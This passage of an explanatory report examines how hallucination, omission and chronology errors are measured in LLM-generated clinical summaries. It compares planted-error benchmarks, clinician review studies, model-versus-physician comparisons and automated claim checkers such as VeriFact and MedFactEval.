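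Gemini also wrote scoring criteria for each sample, 20,288 in total. Sixty licensed physicians from leading Chinese hospitals helped check the material. Two reviewed each sample, and two more joined if the first two disagreed. DeepSeek-R1 then marked the models' answers. The hallucination rate is the share of criteria that the answers failed.

| Model | Dialogues | Case reports | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
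| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.5% | 34.6% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.7% | 32.3% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.4% | 36.0% | 38.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.7% | 53.3% | not given |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.3% | not given | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 | 51.3% | 62.4% | 59.0% |

Claude did much better than the others on the dialogue half, but Gemini was slightly ahead on the case-report half. Gemini's lead may not be real, because it had written the questions and may have recognised its own traps more easily. DeepSeek-R1 marked all the answers, including its own. All six models date from 2025 and are much less capable than those of December 2026.

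The published rates also include failures other than hallucinations. In the tumour index example, one criterion requires the answer to discuss kidney function. A model that correctly rejected the index but did not mention the kidneys would fail one of three criteria and receive a hallucination rate of 33%, although it invented nothing. Lu and colleagues do not report how many criteria are like this, so it is unclear how much of Claude's 29.1% reflects invented or accepted falsehoods.

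They also acknowledge that the score ignores how serious an error is. Allaf and Ozcan make the same criticism of hallucination rates in general. An invented treatment protocol may harm a patient if a clinician acts on it, while an invented citation mostly wastes time, but each counts as one error.

In the case-report half of Lu and colleagues' test, the models answered one deliberately misleading question per report, although Lu and colleagues describe this half as a test of processing and summarising reports. For some of these questions, the right response is to state that the report does not contain the information. This is therefore one of the few tests that give a model credit for stating that something is undocumented.

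### Whether the trap is fair

Critics can object that planted errors are an unfair test, because doctors do not normally put made-up diseases in a record on purpose, and a model that flagged every line as doubtful would be tiring to use. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (2026), a scoping review, classifies the *Communications Medicine* study as one that does not mimic the real world, and gives "intentional misrepresentation" as the reason.

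Real records contain unintentional errors. Medical Economics mentions typing errors, misheard symptoms and mistakes copied forward from earlier notes. Copying is so common that a single wrong diagnosis can appear in dozens of notes and look well established. A false statement affects the model the same way whether someone entered it through malice or haste.

The objection is right that the rates do not predict how often summaries will contain false diagnoses, because that also depends on how often records contain them. If 2% of records contained a false diagnosis and a model repeated it in 65% of those cases, 1.3% of all its summaries would contain a false diagnosis copied from the record. The reply is also right that a hospital needs to know what its tool does with a bad record, and planting an error is an easy way to find out.

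A model can recognise a made-up disease from medical knowledge alone, because no textbook lists it. "Chronic kidney disease" copied from another patient's chart is a real diagnosis, so a model can find reason to doubt it only by comparing it with the patient's own results. Tests with invented terms don't measure this ability, which is needed to catch a common type of error. A better test would plant real diagnoses that conflict with the rest of the record, or change "possible" to "known" in an old note.

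### When repeating an error is faithful

A faithful summariser should repeat a diagnosis planted in the record, but planted-error tests count this as a hallucination. Suppose someone has planted "chronic kidney disease" in the invented patient's note of 5 March. The table shows how four possible summaries would fare under the Mount Sinai rule and under a faithfulness check.

| Treatment of the planted diagnosis | Planted-error test | Faithfulness check |
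|---|---|---|
| "The patient has chronic kidney disease." | Fail | Pass |
| "The patient has chronic kidney disease due to diabetes." | Fail | Fail |
| No mention of the diagnosis | Pass | Pass, though with a possible omission |
| "A note of 5 March lists chronic kidney disease, but the results cover only six days." | Pass | Pass |

Only the second summary is unfaithful, because nothing in the record mentions diabetes. The Mount Sinai studies combine repetition and elaboration in one rate, so a model that only repeated every falsehood would score as badly as one that also invented a cause and a treatment for each.

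The third summary causes the opposite problem. A model can pass the planted-error test by silently leaving out whatever looks odd, but in a real record the odd term may be a misspelt drug or a rare disease that the next doctor needs to know about. The fourth summary is the most useful because it includes the note's content and the reason to doubt it, so a scoring scheme should give it more credit than a summary that omits the term.

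None of these tests directly measures how often a model adds an unsupported diagnosis when summarizing an accurate record. To measure that, researchers could take records whose findings, such as a brief rise in creatinine, suggest a disease but do not establish it, and ask the model for an ordinary summary. Clinicians would decide beforehand which diagnoses each record documents or justifies, and any other diagnosis stated as fact would count as an error. The set should also include patients who have the disease, so that a model could not succeed by leaving out every diagnosis.

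## Clinicians checking summaries of real patients

The most direct way to measure how often ordinary summaries contain errors is to have clinicians compare them with the original records. A model summarises a patient's notes, with no planted errors or trick questions, and clinicians look for statements that the notes do not support and important facts that the summary leaves out.

### How clinicians mark a summary

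Researchers usually take a sample of past visits or hospital stays and remove names and other identifying details from the notes. A model then summarizes each visit or stay. Two clinicians compare every summary with the original notes and label the errors, and a more senior colleague often settles their disagreements.

In some studies, clinicians also rate how much harm each fault could cause if nobody corrected it. Two studies from the University of California, San Francisco, use a scale from 0 to 7, where 1 means distress or inconvenience, 4 means permanent harm and 7 means death. These ratings are predictions, because no patient was treated based on the summaries.

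A doctor who read the five entries for the invented kidney patient would probably notice all three errors in the summary, and could judge that misplacing the ibuprofen is more dangerous than getting the name of a ward wrong. But clinicians differ in these judgements, and real records are much longer.

### Unsupported times and cleaner training data

Kim and colleagues took their eleven labels from an earlier protocol by Hegselmann and colleagues. Annotators using the protocol highlight the shortest passage they would have to replace to make a statement correct. If the notes mention a blood thinner without a dose and the summary gives 5 mg, they highlight only the dose.

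When two labels fit, the one listed first applies. "Unsupported time" comes before "contradicted fact", so the misplaced ibuprofen would count as a time error under the original protocol. The time label covers sequence as well as dates and durations. In one of the protocol's examples, a summary has a family arranging home care during the discharge, although the instruction in the notes was to do it beforehand.

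Discharge instructions are short, plain-language summaries for patients. Two final-year medical students applied the labels to 100 written by doctors and 100 written by models. The generated ones covered only 20 patients, because five models, all versions of Llama 2 or GPT-4, each wrote one per patient.

The main experiment tested whether a model learns to hallucinate from its training examples. Hegselmann and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 100 of the doctors' summaries, which contained 286 statements that the chosen section of the record did not support. They then removed or replaced those statements and trained the model again on the edited summaries. Its hallucinations fell from 2.60 to 1.55 per summary, and it left out no more key facts than before.

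A likely explanation is that a doctor who adds a dose may know it from another page, while a model that learns to add doses has to invent them. In a made-up case whose notes gave no dose, the model trained on the original summaries advised 1,000 mg of metformin, a diabetes drug, twice a day. After the cleaning, unsupported statements about medication fell from nine to one, and those about symptoms, diseases and other findings fell from 16 to seven.

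Each version of the model summarised only 20 patients, and the counts varied widely from patient to patient. If the two sets of summaries are treated as independent, the drop is about 1.5 times its standard error, below the usual threshold of about two for statistical significance. Both versions summarised the same patients, so a paired comparison might give a clearer result. GPT-4 produced 14 hallucinations in 20 summaries when its prompt contained five of the original examples, eight with cleaned examples and nine with no examples.

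The students found two unsupported times among the 114 hallucinations in the generated summaries, compared with 35 among the 286 in the doctors' summaries. This doesn't establish that the models were good at chronology, because the notes came from MIMIC, with blanks in place of dates, and so gave the models few dates to get wrong. The doctors had the full record available when they wrote their summaries and could add details such as how long to wear a sling.

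Two markers clearly find more hallucinations than one. Before the two students compared notes, they had both found the same 67 of the 114 hallucinations, and only one of them had found each of the other 47, so on average each student found about four fifths of the total. If they worked independently and every hallucination was equally easy to see, they both missed about eight more. The number they missed is probably higher, because a hallucination that is hard for one marker to see is usually hard for the other too.

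### Consultation notes and emergency visits

Asgari and colleagues report a hallucination rate of 1.47%, which many later papers quote. Their study used 25 transcripts from PriMock, a public set of mock primary care consultations, though it is usually cited as evidence about clinical records. The researchers generated notes from each transcript in 18 ways, which gave 450 notes. They recruited 50 doctors and assigned two to check each note sentence by sentence.

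The markers called a fault major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Hallucinated sentences were more likely to be major (84 of 191, or 44%) than omissions were (286 of 1,712, or 17%), but major omissions were more than three times as numerous. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan section of the note, where a reader may act on them directly.

The 1.47% is an average over all 18 methods, some of which were much worse than others. In one experiment, the model extracted a list of facts from the transcript, then wrote the note from the list. This two-step method produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, compared with nine for a simpler method with a structured prompt. It seems to account for more than a quarter of all the hallucinations in the study, although it produced only one in 18 of the notes.

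A later prompt reduced major hallucinations from four to one and major omissions from 24 to ten. But the researchers refined their prompts on the same 25 conversations, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones.

For *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams and colleagues drew 100 real patient visits at random from about 200,000. They gave the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 one emergency physician's note from each visit to summarize. The notes had a median length of about 800 words, and GPT-4's summaries had a median of 235. Two trainee emergency physicians checked ten aspects of each summary, from the presenting complaint to the plan.

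| Share of summaries with | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An inaccuracy | 36% | 10% |
| A hallucination | 64% | 42% |
| An omission | 50% | 47% |
| No error of any kind | 10% | 33% |

Here, an inaccuracy is a statement that the note contradicts or whose correct version appears in the note, while a hallucination is a statement with no correct version in the note. GPT-4 produced fewer of both than GPT-3.5, but nearly as many omissions. Its summaries were also about a third shorter, which left less room for details.

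Of the 48 GPT-4 hallucinations that Williams and colleagues list behind the 42% figure, 25 depended on the removal of identifying details or on a strict rule about routine advice. Fifteen were guesses at words that software had removed from the note to protect the patient's identity, and a hospital's own records do not have these gaps. Another seven were advice on when to return to the emergency department, and three were instructions to continue medication as prescribed. Hegselmann and colleagues allow general advice of this kind, but the strict rule was reasonable here because the prompt had told the model to add nothing.

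An emergency physician gave GPT-4's errors a mean harm score of 0.57 out of 7. Most errors were trivial, but three scored 4 or more. Two were omissions of a stroke alert and an eye pressure measurement. The third was a hallucination in which GPT-4 filled a gap in the note with a diagnosis of vertigo probably caused by a stroke, when the patient had a migraine. About three in 100 summaries contained an error that the physician thought could cause permanent harm, which is a more useful figure for a hospital than the mean.

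### From sentences to summaries

A hallucination rate of 1.47% seems far better than one of 42%, but the first is a share of sentences and the second a share of summaries. If each sentence has the same chance p of containing a hallucination, and errors in different sentences are independent, the chance that a summary of n sentences contains at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.0147 and n = 40, this gives 1 − 0.9853⁴⁰, or about 45%. The table applies the formula to notes of other lengths. The notes in Asgari and colleagues' study averaged 29 sentences.

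| Sentences in the summary | Chance of any hallucination | Chance of a major one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14% | 6% |
| 29 | 35% | 17% |
| 40 | 45% | 23% |
| 100 | 77% | 48% |

The rate for GPT-4's emergency summaries can also be converted to a rate per sentence. If the summaries had about 15 words per sentence, they were roughly 16 sentences long, and a rate of 42% per summary corresponds to about 3.4% per sentence. The rates per sentence differ by a factor of little more than two, compared with nearly 30 for the published percentages. Without the 15 guesses at removed words, the emergency rate would be close to 2% per sentence. The remaining gap could easily come from the markers, the prompts or the assumed sentence length.

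Errors may not be independent. A model that misunderstands one statement early in a note may repeat the mistake later, which would concentrate errors in fewer summaries. The average number per summary would be the same, but more summaries would have no errors.

The available data suggest that how hallucinations are spread across summaries depends on the model. GPT-4's 48 hallucinations affected 42 of the 100 emergency summaries, close to the 38 or so expected if they had fallen at random. In the study by Hegselmann and colleagues, the standard deviation of GPT-4's counts was also close to that expected from random scatter (0.86 against 0.84). Llama 2's hallucinations were more clustered, with a standard deviation of 2.39 against an expected 1.61. The simple formula, which assumes random scatter, is therefore a fair approximation for GPT-4 and probably overstates the share of faulty summaries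 for weaker models.

### Counts of wrong times, laboratory values and diagnoses

Most studies of this type report only totals for hallucinations and omissions, so a hospital can't tell from them how often a summary gets the sequence of events wrong. The few that describe errors in more detail give small numbers.

| Study | Summaries | Time or sequence | Laboratory values | Diagnoses and causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
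| Hegselmann and colleagues | 100 | 2 unsupported times | No separate count; 3 unsupported numbers of any kind | 27 unsupported conditions, including symptoms |
| Williams and colleagues, GPT-4 | 100 | 2 interim plans given as final | None wrong or invented | 1 invented diagnosis, 1 invented cause |
| Wrenn and colleagues | 31 | 2 wrong sequences, 7 with inferred times | No separate count | No separate count; 1 inferred diagnosis described |
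| Asgari and colleagues | 450 | No separate count | No separate count | 20 hallucinations about causes |

The transfer calls that Wrenn and colleagues studied are the best direct evidence on timing. Two of the 31 summaries (6%) put events in the wrong order, but with so few calls the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 21%. In seven summaries, GPT-4o also inferred times that nobody had stated in the call. The prompt partly caused this by asking how many minutes had passed since the chest pain began, which GPT-4o had to calculate from the time the pain started and the time of the call. Wrenn and colleagues suggest asking only for times mentioned in the call.

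The chosen calls contained all the key clinical information and the discussion behind the decision to transfer the patient. Calls with missing details might lead a model to guess more often.

Their raters also disagreed a good deal. Two resident physicians scored each summary from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, and their scores matched exactly 62% of the time. The average weighted kappa was only 0.19. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and in its simplest form it compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

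κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

When nearly all scores are 4 or 5, two raters will often match by chance. If chance alone produced 53% agreement, an observed 62% would give a kappa of 0.19. This calculation is only an illustration, because the weighted version of kappa gives partial credit for near misses. One strict rater scored all five of the summaries with the worst agreement, and often commented on timing and missing information. The mean score of 4.6 out of 5 may therefore partly reflect the other raters' leniency.

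High agreement can be misleading too. Williams and colleagues report that their emergency reviewers initially agreed on 93.6% of judgements about hallucinations. Since 93.6% of 100 or 200 summaries isn't a whole number, the figure probably counts the ten aspects of each summary separately. Most aspects had no hallucination, and agreeing on those is easy. If so, there were about 64 disagreements per 100 summaries, more than the 48 hallucinations the reviewers finally confirmed for GPT-4.

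In the emergency study, the timing errors involved plans. GPT-4 twice presented the plan from a change of shift as the final one. In one of these cases, the summary listed laboratory results and psychiatric recommendations for the next clinician to follow up, although the patient was safe to go home according to the final note. The interim plan was in the source, so a marker had to notice that a later entry had replaced it.

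The emergency study is more reassuring about laboratory values. Williams and colleagues had reviewers check laboratory results as a separate item, and none of GPT-4's 58 listed inaccuracies and hallucinations was about one. But each summary came from a single short note in which a physician had already selected the results, so the model did not have to find the latest creatinine among dozens.

In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024), Hartman, Zhang and colleagues used fixed rules to copy laboratory results, vital signs and medication lists into the note. A version of Llama 2 wrote only the narrative parts. The model therefore can't change the copied numbers, but it can still misinterpret them elsewhere in the note.

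Some models added unsupported diagnoses far more often than others. The students in Hegselmann and colleagues' study found 27 unsupported conditions, 23 from the two versions of Llama 2 and four from the three versions of GPT-4, although GPT-4 had written 60 of the 100 summaries. In the emergency study, GPT-4 wrote that one patient's problem was "likely due to cyst or surgery" when the note contained no final diagnosis. As with the false stroke, the model had filled a gap in the text. Hospital records rarely contain words blanked out for privacy, but they do contain unfinished notes and empty fields.

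Errors can be counted more precisely in some specialised reports because they always cover the same few facts. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* tested summaries of operations to remove a clot from an artery in the brain. Four small models had hallucination rates of 23–25%. Of all hallucinations, 45% gave the wrong side of the body and 31% gave the wrong reopened vessel. One model twice misstated the time from the start of the procedure to the return of blood flow. A fixed checklist would also suit ordinary discharge summaries, with separate entries for dates, order of events, laboratory values and diagnoses.

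### How physicians' own summaries compare

Physicians also make mistakes when they write summaries, so a model's error rate is easier to interpret when compared with theirs. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), the second San Francisco study, compared summaries by physicians and GPT-4 Turbo for 100 hospital stays of three to six days. The model received the notes from each stay, up to about 31,000 tokens, and wrote the narrative part of the discharge summary. Twenty-two physicians reviewed both versions without knowing which was which. To count errors, two hospital physicians checked each version against the same notes, and a third person merged their lists.

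| Average per summary | GPT-4 Turbo | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Overall harm score, 0 to 7 | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The model made more errors than the physicians, mostly because it left out twice as much. The difference in hallucinations was small enough to be due to chance. As in the doctors' summaries that Hegselmann and colleagues marked, some of the physicians' hallucinations may be true facts missing from the notes, so the physicians probably invented facts at a rate below 0.31.

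Individual errors were about equally harmful, with average scores of 1.35 for the model and 1.34 for the physicians. The model's summaries still scored worse for overall harm, presumably because each contained more errors. The reviewers found the model's summaries more concise and coherent and the physicians' more comprehensive, but they rated the two about equally for quality and had no clear preference. An overall quality score may therefore not reflect a difference of one error per summary.

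In *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, Yesil (2026) describes a much larger study from five London hospitals, which compared 645 summaries by GPT-4o mini with 649 that clinicians had written during the original stays. Reviewers scored 26.2% of the model's clinical summaries at 3 or higher for potential harm from missing or incorrect information, compared with 45.1% of the clinicians'. For the section with plans and requested actions, the figures were 26.8% and 51.5%.

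Twelve doctors who routinely write discharge summaries reviewed the summaries without knowing whether a clinician or the model had written each one. According to Imperial College London, they would have approved 92% of the model's summaries and 70% of the clinicians' with minor changes or none. The college also says the model's summaries sometimes contained incorrect information.

The harm figures are high for both groups. Reviewers approved 92% of the model's summaries, yet a quarter reached the harm threshold, which is hard to reconcile unless they thought minor changes would remove the danger. Yesil does not give the wording of the harm scale, so a score of 3 in London may not mean the same as in San Francisco, where the scale defines it as temporary harm.

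The most likely reason the two studies disagree is the quality of the clinicians' summaries, since London doctors rejected or wanted major changes to 30% of their colleagues' work. The London prompt may also have helped, because clinicians helped design it. The reviewing differed too. San Francisco reviewers listed individual errors, while London reviewers mainly gave ratings, which are more sensitive to clear writing. A stronger model doesn't explain the disagreement, because GPT-4o mini was a small, cheap model.

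Physicians' summaries did better than the model's in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, which compared 292 pairs from a Dutch academic hospital in April 2025. Eight clinicians, who didn't know which summaries the model had written, scored the two versions about equally for correctness but rated the model's less complete. Both reviewers of a pair trusted the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%. They rejected nine of the model's summaries (3.1%).

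The handoff notes from New York gave a similar result. Hartman and colleagues had three physicians assess a model-written and a physician-written note for each of 50 emergency patients. Of the model's notes, 9.6% contained incorrect material, compared with 2.0% of the physicians'. Hallucinations were few and nearly harmless. Faulty logic was the more serious problem, receiving the second-worst score on a five-point safety scale in 11 of 150 ratings. No physician-written note was rated that low for logic. A study that counted only invented facts would have missed this model's main weakness. Some of the researchers work for Abstractive Health, a company that develops summary software, which makes the unfavourable result more credible.

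Smaller or narrower comparisons also had mixed results. *Human medical documentation significantly outperforms ChatGPT‐4o in critical clinical dimensions* (Camathias, Papp and colleagues, 2026) found human documentation better for 20 young patients with knee problems. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, reviewers scored a model's one-line summaries higher than physicians' for accuracy and completeness. *Evaluating hospital course summarization* (2025) reports that a model's text needed less editing than physicians' to approach a quality standard, but contained more confabulations (hallucinations).

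The comparison between model and physician notes can also change when physicians edit the model's drafts. In a Korean study described in JUCM, an urgent care journal, notes that physicians wrote with a model's help scored 4.38 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 4.20 for notes written without one.

These comparisons show that the realistic alternative to a model's draft is a summary that also contains errors. But a model that matches physicians on average may still be unsafe in some hospitals. London's 45.1% is a low standard, and a hospital whose doctors write better summaries could lose accuracy by adopting the same tool. A hospital would need to measure its own clinicians' summaries first.

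Physicians and models may also make different kinds of errors. Physicians usually know the patient, so they may omit something deliberately, and a colleague can ask them why. A model's unsupported diagnosis has no such explanation. None of the comparisons with physicians counts wrong sequences of events, wrong laboratory values and unsupported diagnoses separately, so a model could match physicians on total errors while making more of the errors that mislead the next clinician.

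### Short stays and older models

Close reading is slow, which limits what researchers can study. Hegselmann and colleagues estimate that marking one summary took 12 to 18 minutes, although the summaries averaged just over 100 words and no source exceeded 4,000 characters. Researchers would need roughly 540 summaries to measure a sequence error rate of about 6% to within two percentage points. At 15 minutes per summary, that would take each marker 135 hours, and longer records would take far longer.

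Researchers therefore choose short records. The emergency study excluded admitted patients and notes of 3,500 tokens or more. The San Francisco discharge study limited the length of stay partly to reduce its reviewers' workload, and only 6,189 of the 145,501 stays in the database met its criteria. In the London study, the median stay was three days. A bad summary can do the most harm to patients with long, complicated stays. Their records also contain the most opportunities for error, so the published error rates are probably too low for them.

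An earlier study from the London group included longer stays. In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the records of 52 patients whose stays averaged 15 days. They removed the original discharge summaries from the input so that the model could not copy them. Doctors would have signed eight of the nine summaries in the final test, and rated the clinical section accurate in seven. Seven out of nine is compatible with a true rate of 40% to 97%. A longer stay did not significantly lower the chance of approval, but with 48 summaries the analysis could have detected only a large effect.

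Removing identifying details makes chronology harder to check. Carenzo and colleagues used notes from which software had deleted names and dates, but they put the notes in order so a reviewer could still see whether a drug came before a test. However, a model that never receives the date of a blood test can't attach the wrong date to it, and a reviewer can't check a date that is missing from the source. Shifting all of a patient's dates by the same number of days would protect privacy and preserve the intervals.

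The models in the San Francisco and London studies are also old, dating from 2023 and 2024. Newer models should hallucinate less, as GPT-4 did compared with GPT-3.5. Omissions may not fall as quickly, because they hardly changed between those two models and depend partly on how short a summary the hospital wants. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a Stanford pilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that 2025 model is also more than a year older than the models of December 2026.

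Khoruzhaya and colleagues cite a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation, of which only one analysed risks to patients and only two tested a model on data from another institution. When clinicians rate harm, they have never met the patient and must imagine what a colleague might do with the summary. The same error could be harmless if the next doctor already knows the patient, but dangerous if that doctor reads only the summary.

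## Software that checks summaries claim by claim

Clinicians can check a few hundred summaries for a study, but not the millions that hospitals now generate. In *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025), seven physicians rated summaries of patients' earlier visits. A typical rating took about ten minutes, although the notes behind each summary came to only about 3,000 words. At that speed, checking Epic's 16 million chart summaries a month would take 2.7 million hours, or about 17,000 clinicians working full time.

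Researchers have therefore tried to automate the check. The software usually splits the summary into atomic claims, searches the record for passages relevant to each claim, has an LLM judge compare the claim with those passages, and adds up the judge's labels.

### Why word overlap was not enough

Older programs scored a summary by its similarity to the source, for example by counting shared words. Adams, Zucker and Elhadad (2023), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization*, compared such scores with the judgement of six clinicians, who marked mistakes in 245 sentences about patients with HIV. The best existing metric had a correlation of 0.54 with the clinicians' marks. The share of words copied from the notes alone had a correlation of 0.46, so rewarding copied text accounted for much of the metrics' agreement with the clinicians.

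Copied text can be wrong. One summary repeated "Rest - as per assessment" from an earlier note when the patient was gravely ill. *MedVAL* (2025) found that older metrics based on text overlap correlated only weakly with physicians' risk grades for radiology summaries.

Adams and colleagues found that the metrics performed better when given one summary sentence and a few relevant source sentences than when given the whole record. The claim-by-claim method also compares a small part of the summary with a few relevant parts of the record.

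### The steps in VeriFact

The best-documented checker of this kind is Stanford's *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025). It uses Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, to rewrite both the summary and the patient's notes as simple statements. For each claim in the summary, the program retrieves up to 50 statements from the notes that resemble it in meaning or wording. The model then gives the claim one of three labels.

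| Label | Meaning | Example for the invented kidney patient |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The record fully supports the claim | "Creatinine was 1.1 on 9 March" |
| Not Supported | The record contradicts the claim or supports only part of it | "Ibuprofen began after 5 March" |
| Not Addressed | The record does not mention the matter | "The patient has diabetes" |

In one example, a generated summary described a man with an infection of the bile ducts. VeriFact labelled 27 of its 30 claims Supported. It rejected the claim that doctors had intubated him because of worsening septic shock, since nurses had recorded that he was intubated for a procedure. It also found no mention in his records of the vomiting described in the summary. The resulting score of 90% gives the vomiting and the reason for intubation equal weight.

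Errors can arise in the first step. One summary listed several tests and then several conditions they had ruled out. The model turned this into a claim that an ultrasound scan of the heart showed no infection around the eyes, which such a scan cannot show.

The number of claims also depends on which model splits the text. Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) found in *FactEHR* that the number of facts per sentence differed up to 2.6-fold between models, as cited in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025). Scores are therefore comparable only between summaries split by the same model.

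### VeriFact's agreement with clinicians

*MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) describes the final test set, which contains 13,070 propositions, some atomic claims and some whole sentences. They come from summaries of the hospital courses of 100 patients in MIMIC. Each patient has two summaries, one written by a physician and one by Llama. Three clinicians labelled every proposition, and their majority vote became the answer key. Labelling a slightly larger early version took 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per label.

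These are the early version's results for the generated summaries:

| Agreement | Atomic claims | Whole sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians with each other | 88.5% | 84.7% |
| VeriFact with the answer key, at best | 88.8% | 92.7% |

*Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (HLTH, 2026) reports 93.2% for the published version of VeriFact, again compared with 88.5% for clinicians. Chung and colleagues thought their early results suggested that VeriFact does better than the average clinician at this task.

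The comparison favours the software, because a majority vote is easier to match than a single colleague. Suppose each clinician picks the right one of two labels with probability *a*, independently of the others. Two clinicians then agree with probability:

a² + (1 − a)²

For atomic claims, an agreement of 88.5% implies that *a* is about 94%, so on this assumption a single clinician would do better than VeriFact. For sentences, *a* is about 92%, and a clinician would do about as well as VeriFact.

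The clinicians' labels, used as the answer key, are also least certain for claims that may be wrong, which matter most. Among atomic claims from generated summaries that at least one clinician labelled Not Supported, pairs of clinicians agreed only 34% of the time. A two-to-one split gives 33%, because only one of the three pairs agrees. The three clinicians were therefore seldom unanimous that a claim was wrong. As with the emergency summaries, overall agreement is high mainly because most claims are correct.

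VeriFact had particular trouble distinguishing facts the patient's record doesn't mention from facts it contradicts. One of its best configurations labeled no sentences in the generated summaries "Not Addressed". A hospital could not rely on these labels to count inventions and contradictions separately.

### The three errors in the invented summary

The invented summary from the start of this report splits into nine claims, three of them false. Each false claim causes a different problem for the checker.

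The chronology error is in the word "then", which puts the start of ibuprofen after the high creatinine. A splitter could easily reduce that sentence to "The patient began ibuprofen" and "The patient stopped ibuprofen on 6 March". Both claims are true, so the error is lost before the judge checks them, and the summary's score rises from six correct claims out of nine to six out of eight.

Even if the splitter keeps the order of events, the judge still has to compare two dates. VeriFact did about equally well whether it listed the retrieved statements by date or by relevance, and Chung and colleagues suggest that the judge was insensitive to order and time cues. A developer could instead have the splitter write "Ibuprofen began after the creatinine of 1.6" as a separate claim and let a program compare the dates. *DOSSIER* (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024) describes a related system that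 turns a claim such as "The patient took blood thinners within the past 12 hours" into a query of the record's tables.

The laboratory error is a creatinine of 1.6 labelled "normal". The judge needs the reference range to reject it, but VeriFact searches only notes, which may not include the range. A result from the wrong day is even harder to catch. If a summary gave 1.6 as the patient's latest creatinine, the search would find a note with that number, and the judge might label the claim Supported. Adams and colleagues warned in 2023 that matching an outdated result to its source gives "a false sense of clinical correctness" unless the checker also has the later results. A short list of relevant passages helps with most claims but can leave out the one result that makes a claim false. Checking laboratory values directly against the table is safer.

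The diagnosis of chronic kidney disease should fail the check because no entry mentions it. If a doctor had written "possible chronic kidney disease" on 5 March, a judge that only looked for the words would wrongly accept the claim. To prevent this, the judge's prompt in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) includes the rule "Certainty is part of the claim." A claim counts as contradicted if it states a suspicion as fact or hedges an established finding.

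Like any faithfulness check, VeriFact would also pass a false diagnosis that had been copied into the patient's record from someone else's chart. It removes exact duplicates from its search results, but slightly reworded copies of the diagnosis could still take up most of the 50 places and displace a later note that corrected it.

### Key facts and missing information

Claim-checking misses omissions because it checks only the claims in the summary. MedFactEval, a framework by Grolleau and colleagues, starts from the facts the summary should contain. Senior physicians read the original discharge summaries of 30 Stanford patients and named three key facts for each, such as a new diagnosis, a change of treatment or an essential follow-up. One was that a patient would return the next week to have a small skin cancer removed. Ten language models then voted on whether a generated summary included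 each fact and, in a separate vote, whether the summary contradicted it.

For the invented patient, a key fact might be "Creatinine rose to 1.6 after the patient started ibuprofen". A summary that omitted the high result would fail the first vote. A summary that said ibuprofen was started after the rise should fail the second vote, because the key fact includes the order of events.

To test the jury, seven physicians judged the presence of the 90 facts in summaries from two systems. Agreement, measured by kappa, was:

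| Summaries written with | Jury and seven-physician majority |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.75 |

For the GPT-4o summaries, a single physician's agreement with the majority of the other six was 0.67. Grolleau and colleagues conclude that the jury is no worse than one physician, allowing a margin of 0.10. The evidence is good for GPT-4o but weaker for DeepSeek-R1, where the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.11 in the physician's favour, slightly past the margin, to 0.15 in the jury's. That interval implies a p-value of roughly 0.03 or 0.04, but the reported value is below 0.001.

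Omissions were the most common failure. GPT-4o's summaries written from a single prompt contained only 48% of the key facts. Contradiction rates ranged from 10% to 25% across systems. In one case, the jury flagged a summary that described a switch from one blood thinner to another as the start of a new drug, which hid the patient's earlier treatment. But the seven physicians judged only whether facts were present, so the kappas do not validate the jury's verdicts on contradictions.

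Three facts cover little of a hospital stay. The physicians took them from the original discharge summary, so the facts were unlikely to include anything its author had forgotten. Someone also has to choose the facts for each patient, so this method suits regular testing on a fixed set of cases better than it suits checking every summary.

### PDSQI-9 and a model that applies it

A hospital may also want to rate the whole summary. Croxford and colleagues adapted an older scale for physicians' notes to create PDSQI-9, which rates whether a summary is accurate, thorough, organized, useful, comprehensible, succinct, synthesized, cited, and free of stigmatizing language. Invented facts lower the accuracy score, and omissions lower the thoroughness score. A wrong creatinine value and an unsupported diagnosis both lower the accuracy score, so a reader can't tell from that score which error occurred.

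Seven physicians completed 779 evaluations of 200 summaries. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of consistency that reaches 1 when raters agree fully, was 0.867. This figure applies to the panel's average rating, and the standard conversion for a panel of seven gives about 0.5 for a single physician. Agreement was also easier than it would be in normal use, because the researchers had told models to put errors into many of the summaries, and raters agree more easily when some summaries are plainly bad.

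Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, then had language models score summaries on the scale. Some of the researchers work for Epic, which sells summary software. On 40 test summaries, the scores from OpenAI's o3-mini had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the physicians' scores. Each evaluation took 22 seconds and cost about five cents.

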